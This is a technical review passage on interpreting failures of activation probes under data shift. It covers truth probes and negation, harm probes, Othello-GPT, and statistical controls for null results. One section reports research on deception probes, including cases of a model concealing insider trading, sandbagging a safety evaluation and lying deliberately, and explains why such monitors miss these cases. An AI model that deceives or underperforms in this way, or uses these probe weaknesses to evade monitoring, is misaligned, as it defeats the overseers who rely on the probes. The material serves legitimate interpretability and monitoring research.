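Thresholds also need to be set without labels from the shifted test set. *Latent Undertow* kept the threshold at a probability of 0.5 for every dataset it held out, and Kramár and colleagues set theirs on validation data that differed from the test data. If a probe's scores have drifted but still rank the prompts correctly, moving the threshold after seeing the shifted labels can completely hide the probe's failure. An operator would not have those labels when new prompts arrive and would have to use the old threshold.

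## Reading a fall in score on shifted data

A probe that scores 95% on familiar data and 50% on new data has failed as a detector, but those two scores don't show why. At least five things can cause such a fall, and they lead to different conclusions about the model. The most useful extra score is that of a reference probe, a probe of the same kind trained on one part of the shifted data and tested on another.

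| Cause of the fall | Check |
|---|---|
| The probe followed a cue | Balance the cue in familiar data. The old probe fails there too |
| The model does not represent the property in the new data | A reference probe also fails, even with plenty of labels |
| The model represents the property in another direction | The old probe still works on familiar data with the cue balanced, and a reference probe works on the new data |
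| The threshold no longer fits | AUROC holds up while accuracy falls, and a new threshold restores the accuracy |
| The labels changed meaning | Relabel a sample of both datasets by one written definition |

If the reference probe succeeds on the shifted data, the old probe may have relied on a cue, or the model may use a different direction for the shifted data. Testing the reference probe on the familiar data helps distinguish these explanations. If it succeeds there too, one direction works for both datasets and the old probe did not learn it.

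These scores cannot show whether the labels have changed meaning, because a reference probe learns to predict the new labels whatever they mean. Someone has to read the examples to find out. The causes can also occur together, as they do in several of the studies below.

### A worked example with two bits

Suppose a probe can read two bits from a model's activations. The first is a cue, such as whether the prompt contains an alarming word, and it matches the label in 95% of the training prompts. The second is the model's own classification of the prompt as harmful or harmless, which is correct 80% of the time. Harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, and the two bits are independent given the label.

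The best probe weights each bit by its log-odds, the logarithm of how much more often it is right than wrong:

cue: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

property: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39.

If we write each bit as +1 for "harmful" and −1 for "harmless", the probe's score is 2.94 × cue + 1.39 × property. The cue has the larger weight, so the probe's prediction always matches the cue and is right 95% of the time.

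Now suppose the cue becomes random in the test data, while the property bit works as before. The four possible scores occur this often:

| Cue | Property bit | Score | Share of harmful prompts | Share of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 4.33 | 40% | 10% |
| + | − | 1.56 | 10% | 40% |
| − | + | −1.56 | 40% | 10% |
| − | − | −4.33 | 10% | 40% |

At a threshold of zero, the probe flags half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is 50%. To get the AUROC, take each score a harmful prompt can have and multiply its share by the chance of beating a random harmless prompt, with ties counting half:

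0.4 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.65.

A reference probe trained on the shifted data learns to ignore the cue and gets 80% right.

The 95% accuracy on familiar data rules out very little, because the cue alone would give the same score. The 50% accuracy on shifted data shows that the probe's decisions no longer track the label, but not why. The AUROC of 0.65 on shifted data is more informative. A probe that used only the cue would have an AUROC of 0.5, so this one must have picked up some of the property. The threshold is not the whole problem, because the AUROC fell from 0.98 on the familiar data, and AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Even the best new threshold, anywhere between 1.56 and 4.33, gives an accuracy of only 65%.

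The reference probe gets 80% right on the shifted data, so the new activations contain useful information. It also gets 80% right on the familiar data, so the direction hasn't changed. The remaining explanation is that the old probe relies on the cue. This reliance was already detectable in the familiar data. In a test set of 1,000 familiar prompts, the cue contradicts the label in about 50, and the old probe gets all of them wrong.

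Reference probes can also learn new cues. Suppose the harmful prompts in the shifted data come mostly from one source, and a probe that recognises the source can predict the label 90% of the time. The reference probe will then learn to recognise the source and score 90%, whether or not the representation still encodes the property. It therefore needs the same controls as any other probe, including a text baseline trained on the shifted data and a test on a third dataset. If there are too few shifted examples to train the reference probe well, its score will understate how much information the representation holds about the property.

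### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reached a verdict on truth probes that later work partly reversed. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell that trains small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones. Their probes read the activations of LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta. After training on topics such as animals, cities and inventions, the probes also did well on scientific facts, a topic that was not in the training data.

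Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained a second set of probes on all the affirmative topics plus 550 negated statements about companies. About half of the negated facts are true. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Layer (of 60) | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negations in training |
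|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data. One candidate was "true and contains no negation". A probe for that feature would reject every negated statement and score about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong on the negation of every statement it had classified correctly, and score about 18%. The probes trained without negations scored between these two figures.

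Marks and Tegmark responded later in 2023 by training on both affirmative and negated statements. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), a linear probe trained on both kinds of statement about one topic also worked for both kinds on other topics, while a probe trained only on affirmative statements failed on negations. It was still unclear whether the models had one truth direction or several narrow ones.

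Bürger and colleagues approximate a statement's activations as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive vector t_P points towards the true statements among affirmative ones, but towards the false statements among negated ones.

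This explains the failure on negations. For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false lies along t_G + t_P. For negated statements, it lies along t_G − t_P. A probe that points along the first direction separates negated statements in proportion to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

If the general part is larger than the polarity-sensitive part, the probe still works on negated statements. If the two are equal, the probe drops to chance, and if the polarity-sensitive part is larger, the probe ranks true negated statements below false ones. A probe can therefore fail completely on negated statements even though the activations contain a direction that would have worked.

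Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions to layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. When they held out a topic, ordinary logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement reached 94.5% accuracy and their method reached 93.9%. They also tested 104 clear lies and truthful replies that the model produced in role-playing scenarios, such as selling a house with termites. Their method classified 95% correctly and logistic regression 79%.

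Later studies found that this result depends on the model and the layer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low bar. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Four kinds of probe gave similar results in the more capable models, so Bao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the probes. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights gave AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on one topic, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

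However, Bao and colleagues used a single layer for each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their probe for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10 but recovered in the middle layers.

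The formula predicts this. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the pair of directions as a stage in the model's processing. Bao and colleagues also probed the 8B models at about this depth, so some of the failures they found might have disappeared a few layers later.

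The choice of layer doesn't obviously explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed the last layers of a larger model. Only about 3% of the statements in their second training set were negated, which may have been too few to outweigh the rest. Their conclusion about their own probes still holds, but inferring from it that language models have no representation of truth that generalizes to negated statements would be a false negative, at least for the models tested since.

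Their broader objection is harder to answer. Researchers can only train truth probes on statements they can label with confidence, and in such data truth coincides with many other properties. Training on both affirmative and negated statements rules out a probe that tracks "true and contains no negation", but not one that tracks "true and commonly believed", which fits "Paris is not in Australia" as well as "Paris is in France". In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger conceded that the general direction could be a combination of other features, because nobody can test every possible shift. The paper also reports that true and false statements about cities could still be separated after both directions were removed, which suggests that the activations contain additional features that track truth for a single topic.

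Negated statements help test the rival explanation that probes detect how likely a sentence is to be written. In the comments on *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), a co-author of Marks and Tegmark's work reports that the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text is −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that measured likelihood would rank many of the false statements above true ones, but truth probes often worked on these statements. To separate truth from what people believe, researchers need common misconceptions or disputed claims. The post used TruthfulQA, a collection of questions with plausible but false answers, though the post's author doubts that this is enough.

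### When the direction changes with the task

Poulis and colleagues also used reference probes on harder statements about the same cities. One task is to judge whether exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country, and another is to give the number among five cities. A probe trained on the lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the lists of five, while a reference probe trained on the lists of five reached 0.82. The 0.82 is good evidence that the model can track the truth of such statements, though not perfectly. Without the reference probe, a reader could wrongly conclude from the 0.57 that it can't.

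The reference score could still come from a new cue. Poulis and colleagues balanced the lists of five across the stated numbers, which should prevent the probe from relying on the number alone. But harder statements are also longer, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out that length affects the transfer.

Even the wording of the prompt can change the direction a probe finds. Adding "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the directions of newly trained probes almost perpendicular to those of probes trained without the question. The probes trained without it lost a lot of accuracy in some layers when the question was present. The statements and their labels were the same, so this is a fairly clear example of a change in direction. The prompts also ended in different punctuation, but a control with the same final punctuation gave consistent results in the layers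 that mattered.

### Scores between a floor and a ceiling

A floor and a ceiling, as described earlier for conditional probing, also make a transferred probe's score easier to interpret. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, turned this comparison into a single number:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In addition problems, for instance, the models accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit is one too high. Training each of eight models on each of 12 datasets gave 96 quirky models.

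A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn to detect either the truth or the answer the model is about to give, because the two always agree there but differ on Bob's prompts. The ceiling was the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor was the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts that ended in opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. Its probes had therefore mostly learned to detect the truth rather than the model's upcoming answer.

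In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. A reference probe trained on correct labels in Bob's own prompts recovered 98.4%. The activations therefore held nearly all of the information about the correct answers even when the model gave Bob's wrong ones, and most of the best method's shortfall came from transferring the probe.

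The result also depends on the layer. Probes on later layers more often followed the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that achieved at least 95% of the best layer's lead over chance on familiar data. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts.

Dividing by the gap between the floor and the ceiling gives misleading scores when the gap is small. For questions about regional capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. Ordinary logistic regression recovered −93% of the gap, but its AUROC was about 0.85, only about 0.04 below the floor. For questions about authors, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the share recovered ranged from −2,380% to 538% across methods. Reports of normalised scores should therefore include the floor and the ceiling.

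*How well do truth probes generalise?* compared its probes with a ceiling but not a floor. It trained about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat by combining eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each probe on all the datasets. "Recovered accuracy" is the transferred probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on the test dataset. In the middle and late layers, 36% of probes recovered more than 80%, and the best recovered 92.8% on average.

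These figures would be lower if they were measured from chance rather than from zero. On a two-way task where the reference probe has 95% accuracy, a probe with 76% accuracy has recovered 76 / 95, or 80%, by this measure. Counting only accuracy above chance, it has recovered (76 − 50) / (95 − 50), or 58%. If the reference probe had 62.5% accuracy, guessing would recover 80%. A commenter raised this problem, and the author replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible, but the post gives only one of them, 99.3%.

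The post also caps recovered accuracy at 100%, which hides any case where a transferred probe beats the reference probe. Such a case would be a sign that the reference is too weak to serve as a ceiling.

### Deception probes and the meaning of their labels

A deception probe is supposed to detect that a model is misleading someone, which is different from detecting that a statement is false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built one by giving Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct pairs of instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive person. They followed both instructions with the same factual statement, as if the model had written it, and trained a logistic regression to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement.

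The probe detected deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in situations quite different from its training data, including an AI trader that conceals insider trading and a model that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. This is impressive transfer from such simple training data. But the probe also flagged some honest responses as deceptive, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

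In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to Gemma 2 9B and ten collections of deceptive and honest responses. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would not learn whether the statement turned out true or false. With the original instructions, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across the ten collections. Reference probes trained on each collection reached at least 0.993 on nine of them.

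The activations therefore do contain information that separates the two kinds of response, despite the low scores. It is less clear what the reference probes detected. Deceptive and honest responses in the same collection can differ in scenario, format or tone, and if some of these cues are easy to detect, they could explain the near-perfect scores on nine collections. A text baseline for each collection would show how much these cues matter.

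Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, factual statements, layer and choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The researchers infer that deception takes several forms and that each needs its own probe.

Their evidence for this is mixed. The original instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, which they chose on separate validation examples, gave 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 types of deception for each collection raised the mean to 0.797, but they made this choice after seeing the test scores. When they split each collection in half and chose the best probe on one half, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time. This is well above the 6% expected by chance,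 but the best probe still often changed with the sample. On synthetic data with a known type of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in eight of 16 cases.

Some of the variation could come from a change in what the labels mean. The training labels record which instruction the model received, while the test labels record whether its response was deceptive. In one test, the model is instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, but it admits a damaging fact. The original probe flagged this honest answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, the probe learned to detect conflict with the instructions rather than dishonesty.

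Probes transferred much less well in an August 2026 experiment on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes were trained directly on one of three collections (role-playing, insider trading and deliberate underperformance) and tested on the other two. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a collection and 0.468 across collections. Probes trained on role-playing reached only 0.157 to 0.273 on deliberate underperformance, which means they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

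Reversing their scores would have given about 0.73 to 0.84, but an operator would need labels from the new data to know that the scores were inverted. Format is a likely cause, because the role-playing responses are free-form dialogue and the underperformance responses are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on underperformance scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out examples even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which also suggests that an easy cue was available.

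The experiment doesn't contradict the original results, since it used different training data as well as smaller models. The labels also changed meaning. Llama-3.3-70B had written all the responses and the small models only read them, so "deceptive" described the larger model's behaviour rather than the small models' own.

Truth labels and deception labels can differ even when the model under study writes the text. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A truth probe that classifies such a statement as true is correct by its own definition, but the result would count as a miss on a test for deception. Researchers who probe only for truth must still define how to label statements that are neither true nor false. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large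 Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a probe's boundary moves when that definition changes.

A better test requires models that say the opposite of what they believe, and evidence of what they believe. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to do this and verified their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. On lies caused by a prompt, four detectors improved with model capability across 31 models. On the 13 trained models, the two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities all did much worse. A judge that read the reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning showed their beliefs.

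Verifying the beliefs makes it less likely that wrong labels caused this fall. But training a model to lie could change how it represents truth, so the old probes may point in the wrong direction. Training a new probe on some lying models and testing it on others would help to distinguish this change from an absence of information.

### Harm probes, successor models and thresholds

A change in direction doesn't always ruin a probe. Tsatsos trained the harm probes described in the first section on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that stronger model's written reasoning). The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

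Geometry explains part of this. If the two classes form equally large round clouds and a probe is off by an angle θ, it keeps a share cos θ of the separation between them. Tsatsos measures separation in units of the clouds' spread,

d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For the distilled Llama model, the rotation was 35.1°, and a reference probe trained on that model reached 0.930. Keeping cos 35.1°, or 82%, of the separation would lower the AUROC to about 0.89. The transferred probe actually reached 0.897. AUROC is not very sensitive to separation when it is already high, so even a large rotation costs little.

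Tsatsos also measured 38 other directions, based on labels such as whether the prompt is long or begins with "How", and found that distillation rotated them by similar amounts. A large angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor reason to discard a probe. Testing the probe on the successor is a more reliable way to decide whether to keep it.

Changing the prompts reduced performance more than changing the model did. On the base models, the AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on XSTest, but between 0.669 and 0.840 on OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts because these received lower scores.

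A new threshold could catch more of the toxic prompts, but it would also flag many benign ones. For one Qwen model, the AUROC on OR-Bench was 0.702. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that caught 90% of the toxic prompts would also flag about 70% of the benign ones. This poor ranking is a separate problem from the choice of threshold, and it fits the finding in *False Sense of Security* that harm probes can respond to how a request sounds.

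Differences in labeling may also contribute to the fall in score. In XSTest, "unsafe" means that a well-calibrated model should refuse the request. The OR-Bench labels come from that benchmark's moderation procedure, which may set a different boundary between safe and unsafe requests.

The successor models show threshold drift more clearly. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, although their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. They ranked the prompts about as well as before, but the benign prompts' scores had risen relative to the fixed threshold. An auditor who checked only the AUROC would have missed the increase in false positives.

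Truth probe scores drift as well. Bürger and colleagues found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds, and that scores along the general truth direction shrink towards zero as statements get longer. Their method therefore includes a direction for polarity and multiplies the truth score by the square root of the number of tokens. They expect much longer texts to need a better correction.

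Earlier in their study, they avoided the problem by subtracting each dataset's average from its activations. This uses no truth labels, but it assumes that about half the statements in the dataset are true. If 90% were true, the average would lie close to the true statements, and a threshold there could label many of them false. An operator who receives statements one at a time has no such average to subtract, so a probe tested this way still needs a threshold that works without it.

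## What it takes to show that a property is absent

Suppose a probe for deception is right 50% of the time on two equally common classes. This shows that one kind of probe, trained on a certain number of examples, could not predict one set of labels from the activations at one layer and one token. Changing any of these might change the result. Braun, whose probes look for signs that a model saw a text in training, lists several ways a probe could miss such a signal. The signal could be nonlinear, it could be at a different token, or rescaling the activations could have suppressed it.

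Hardly any property of a text is strictly absent from a model's vectors, as the dispute over mutual information showed, so a study that calls a property absent can at most show that a given kind of probe cannot read it above a stated level. Some low scores don't show even that, because an old probe may fail on new data where a reference probe succeeds, and a near-zero gap between two labelling rules may only mean that the rules are too similar.

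### Positive controls

A positive control tests a probing method on a property known to be present. If the method misses that property, its failure to find another one is weak evidence that the other is absent.

The easiest positive control to run uses a related property at the same layer and token. A researcher who can't read deception from the last token of a prompt could check whether the same kind of probe, trained on the same number of labels, can read the prompt's topic there. Success makes some mistakes unlikely, such as saving the activations of the wrong token. But topic is probably much easier to read than deception, so the method could pass this test and still miss a fainter signal.

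A researcher can plant a signal by shifting the activations of two groups apart by a known amount, then repeat the whole analysis to find the detection floor, the smallest shift it reliably detects. Braun did this with two kinds of simulated activations. At a strength of 1.5 on the study's scale, the test detected the signal in 86% of runs with one simulator and 78% with the other. At a strength of 3 it detected the signal in every run, and below about 1 it missed too often to be useful. Braun therefore recommends reporting the detection floor next to any null result. However, a model may store the real property in a different form from the planted signal.

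The most realistic positive control is a model trained to have the property. Braun tested models whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to the training data, some once and others twice. The test found nothing in either case, so finding nothing in an ordinary model is no evidence that the model never saw the questions. Braun proposes training further models on 0 to 32 copies of the same text to find out how many copies the test needs, but warns that the answer may not hold for larger models.

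A model's behaviour can sometimes serve as a positive control too. If a model performs a task that seems to require some information but a probe can't decode it, the model may encode the information in a form the probe can't detect.

### The Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to continue games of Othello. They gave it the moves of 20 million random games but never the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

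The legal moves depend on the board, so the researchers trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes got 20.4% of tiles wrong at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form". An MLP probe got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network and at least 25.4% wrong on the untrained one, so the MLP was probably not reconstructing the board by itself. Without the MLP probe, the researchers could easily have concluded that the network had learned very little about the board.

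In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" (the current player's) or "yours" (the opponent's) instead of "black" or "white". The table gives the percentage accuracy at the best layer.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0 |
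| Black, white, empty | MLP | 98.7 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6 |

A little algebra shows why the labels mattered so much. Let q be +1 for a disc of the current player and −1 for a disc of the opponent, and let t be +1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

colour = q × t.

Suppose the activations contain both q and t, each of which is either +1 or −1. A linear probe can compute only a score of the form a·q + b·t + k. To get the colour right, the score must be positive when q and t are equal and negative when they differ. Adding the scores for the two equal cases gives 2k, so k must be positive. Adding the scores for the two unequal cases also gives 2k, so k must be negative. No linear probe can therefore get the colour right in all four cases, even though one could read q or t perfectly on its own. An MLP can multiply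 q and t, and Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the original MLP probe did something equivalent.

Nanda's post also describes a more direct test of this explanation. On odd-numbered moves black is always the current player, so "black" and "mine" are the same label. A linear probe trained on only odd moves, or only even moves, was almost perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other moves once Nanda reversed its output. The information was encoded linearly, but its relation to the colour labels reversed with every move.

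The linear colour probe, with 75% accuracy, was probably doing little more than telling empty tiles from occupied ones. Whether a tile is occupied is easy to read because a disc never leaves the board. About 53% of tiles are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of every disc would get 53 + 47/2, or about 76%, right.

Both teams also changed the network's representation of the board and checked whether its predicted moves changed to match. They counted each legal move it left out and each illegal move it included as an error. Without intervention, the network's predictions averaged 2.72 errors when scored against a board with one disc's colour flipped. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the MLP probe reported the new board, which reduced the average to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction and got 0.10. These interventions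 confirm that the network uses its representation of the board. They would not have revealed the problem with the labels, because the intervention using the MLP trained on colours worked almost as well as the one using "mine" and "yours".

Legal play doesn't prove that the network always computes the whole board first. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few tiles are left. Good behaviour is a reason to doubt a null result, but it doesn't guarantee that the network performs every intermediate step that seems necessary.

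*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found evidence of the board layout in seven other language models trained on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The Othello result therefore doesn't seem to be specific to one network.

Other properties may have no obvious counterpart to "mine" and "yours", but a researcher can still train separate probes on natural subsets of the data, such as one speaker or one type of prompt. If these probes succeed and a probe trained on the pooled data fails, the model may represent the same label differently in different subsets.

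### When shuffled labels cannot give a significant result

To test whether a probe's score could be due to chance, a researcher can shuffle the labels, train a new probe and repeat this m times. If b of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

The 1s added in the formula count the real labels as one more possible arrangement. If the labels have no relation to the activations, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact, which broadly require that no arrangement, including the original, is used twice. Repeats are rarely a problem, since even 30 labels split evenly between two classes have about 155 million arrangements.

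With ten shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the real probe beats all ten. A study that uses ten shuffles and a threshold of 0.05 will therefore report "not significant" whatever the model has learned. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. Many studies make the opposite mistake and calculate the p-value as b/m, where b is the number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real probe and m is the total number of shuffles. This can give a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) say in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* that most published p-values from such tests are too low by about 1/m.

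The shuffled probes must go through the same procedure as the real one, including training. Braun compared this with a shortcut that keeps the trained probe and only resamples the test items. In simulations with no signal, the shortcut gave a false positive in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs, and retraining gave one in 2.0% to 2.5%. The shuffles must also preserve any structure the probe could use, such as a token's position.

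Retraining thousands of probes need not be slow. Braun uses ridge regression, a linear method whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels,

predictions = Π × labels.

The matrix Π depends only on the activations and how the data are split, so the researcher computes it once and multiplies it by each set of shuffled labels. For 1,000 items per class and activations with 2,048 entries, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after a 6.5-second setup. Braun estimates that training all the probes from scratch would have taken 1.9 hours.

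If a study reports the best score across many layers, the shuffled control must also use the best score. After each shuffle, the researcher probes every layer and keeps the highest score, then compares the real maximum with these maxima. Otherwise, a chance result can look like a weak signal. If chance alone moves each layer's score by about 2 percentage points around 50%, the best of 30 independent layers will average about 54% even if none of them contains anything useful. Shuffling automatically accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers because every layer is probed with the same shuffled labels.

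### "Not significant" and "smaller than a stated margin"

A probe that gets 54 of 100 balanced test items right isn't significantly better than guessing. But the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 44% to 64%, so the result is compatible with a fairly useful probe. To show that any effect is small, the researcher has to choose a margin in advance, for example 55% accuracy, and show that the whole plausible range lies below it. The usual approach requires

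accuracy + 1.645 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n) < margin,

where n is the number of independent test items. The left side is an upper limit that the true accuracy exceeds in about 5% of studies.

The required number of items follows from this. If the probe's true accuracy is 50% and the researcher wants an 80% chance of showing that it is below 50% plus a margin d, then

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / d².

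A margin of 5 percentage points requires about 619 independent items, and a margin of 2 points requires about 3,865. Items that share a sentence or a template are not independent, so a study that probes every token of 100 sentences has far fewer effective items than tokens.

Testing several layers makes a claim of absence harder to support, because every layer must pass before the researcher can conclude that none exceeds the margin. With 619 items, each layer has an 80% chance of passing, so 30 independent layers would all pass only about 0.1% of the time. Raising the joint chance to 80% would take roughly 1,700 items. Choosing only the layer with the lowest score would require fewer items but provide no evidence about the others.

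The margin should reflect the smallest effect that matters, and a planted signal can help to choose it. If two equally common groups have normally distributed scores whose means differ by s standard deviations, the best threshold gives an accuracy of Φ(s/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. A signal that weak would be nearly useless for detecting individual lies, but it could matter for a claim about whether a model represents lying at all.

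These calculations cover only the test data. A probe trained on too little data can score 50% on a million test items even when a better-trained probe would do well. Repeating the analysis with more training data, or with a planted signal, helps show whether the probe had enough training data.

*On the data requirements of probing* examines how much data researchers need to compare two probes or two representations. It uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the items on which exactly one of the two probes is right. If the first probe alone is right on n₁ items and the second alone on n₂, the test statistic is

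(n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂).

The paper measures the test's power by repeatedly drawing samples from its data and calculating the share in which the test detects a difference. The target is a power of at least 0.8.

The number of test items needed varied widely. 256 were enough to distinguish BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text. Distinguishing BERT from the static word vectors GloVe on verb tense took more than 1,024, and 4,096 were enough. As a positive control for the comparison itself, random noise of known strength was added to GloVe vectors. Detecting the noise took 1,024 test items when its variance was 0.1 and up to 16,384 when it was 0.03. A study with 1,000 items could therefore report no difference between representations that do differ.

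Its treatment of one null result is less convincing. A linear probe and a small MLP did not differ significantly in accuracy at detecting swapped words in a sentence, even with about 16,400 test items. The paper concludes that the comparison "collapses", meaning that there is no difference to find. But a non-significant test can't establish this without a margin that defines how small a difference counts as negligible. The average gap with that many items was still 1.3 percentage points, which might be negligible for some purposes but not others.

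### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

The controls in this report can give conflicting results. A probe may score far above a text baseline but no better than a probe on an untrained network, or an MLP may succeed where a linear probe fails. Intervening on the model can help settle such cases, because a representation that the model demonstrably uses can't be just a product of the probe. But an intervention that doesn't change the model's behavior is much harder to interpret than one that does.

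In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until the latest probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered activations.

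Removing many directions can hurt a model regardless of what information those directions contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because the input in this version of the test included the word to be predicted.

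| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right after random removal (%) | Words right after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

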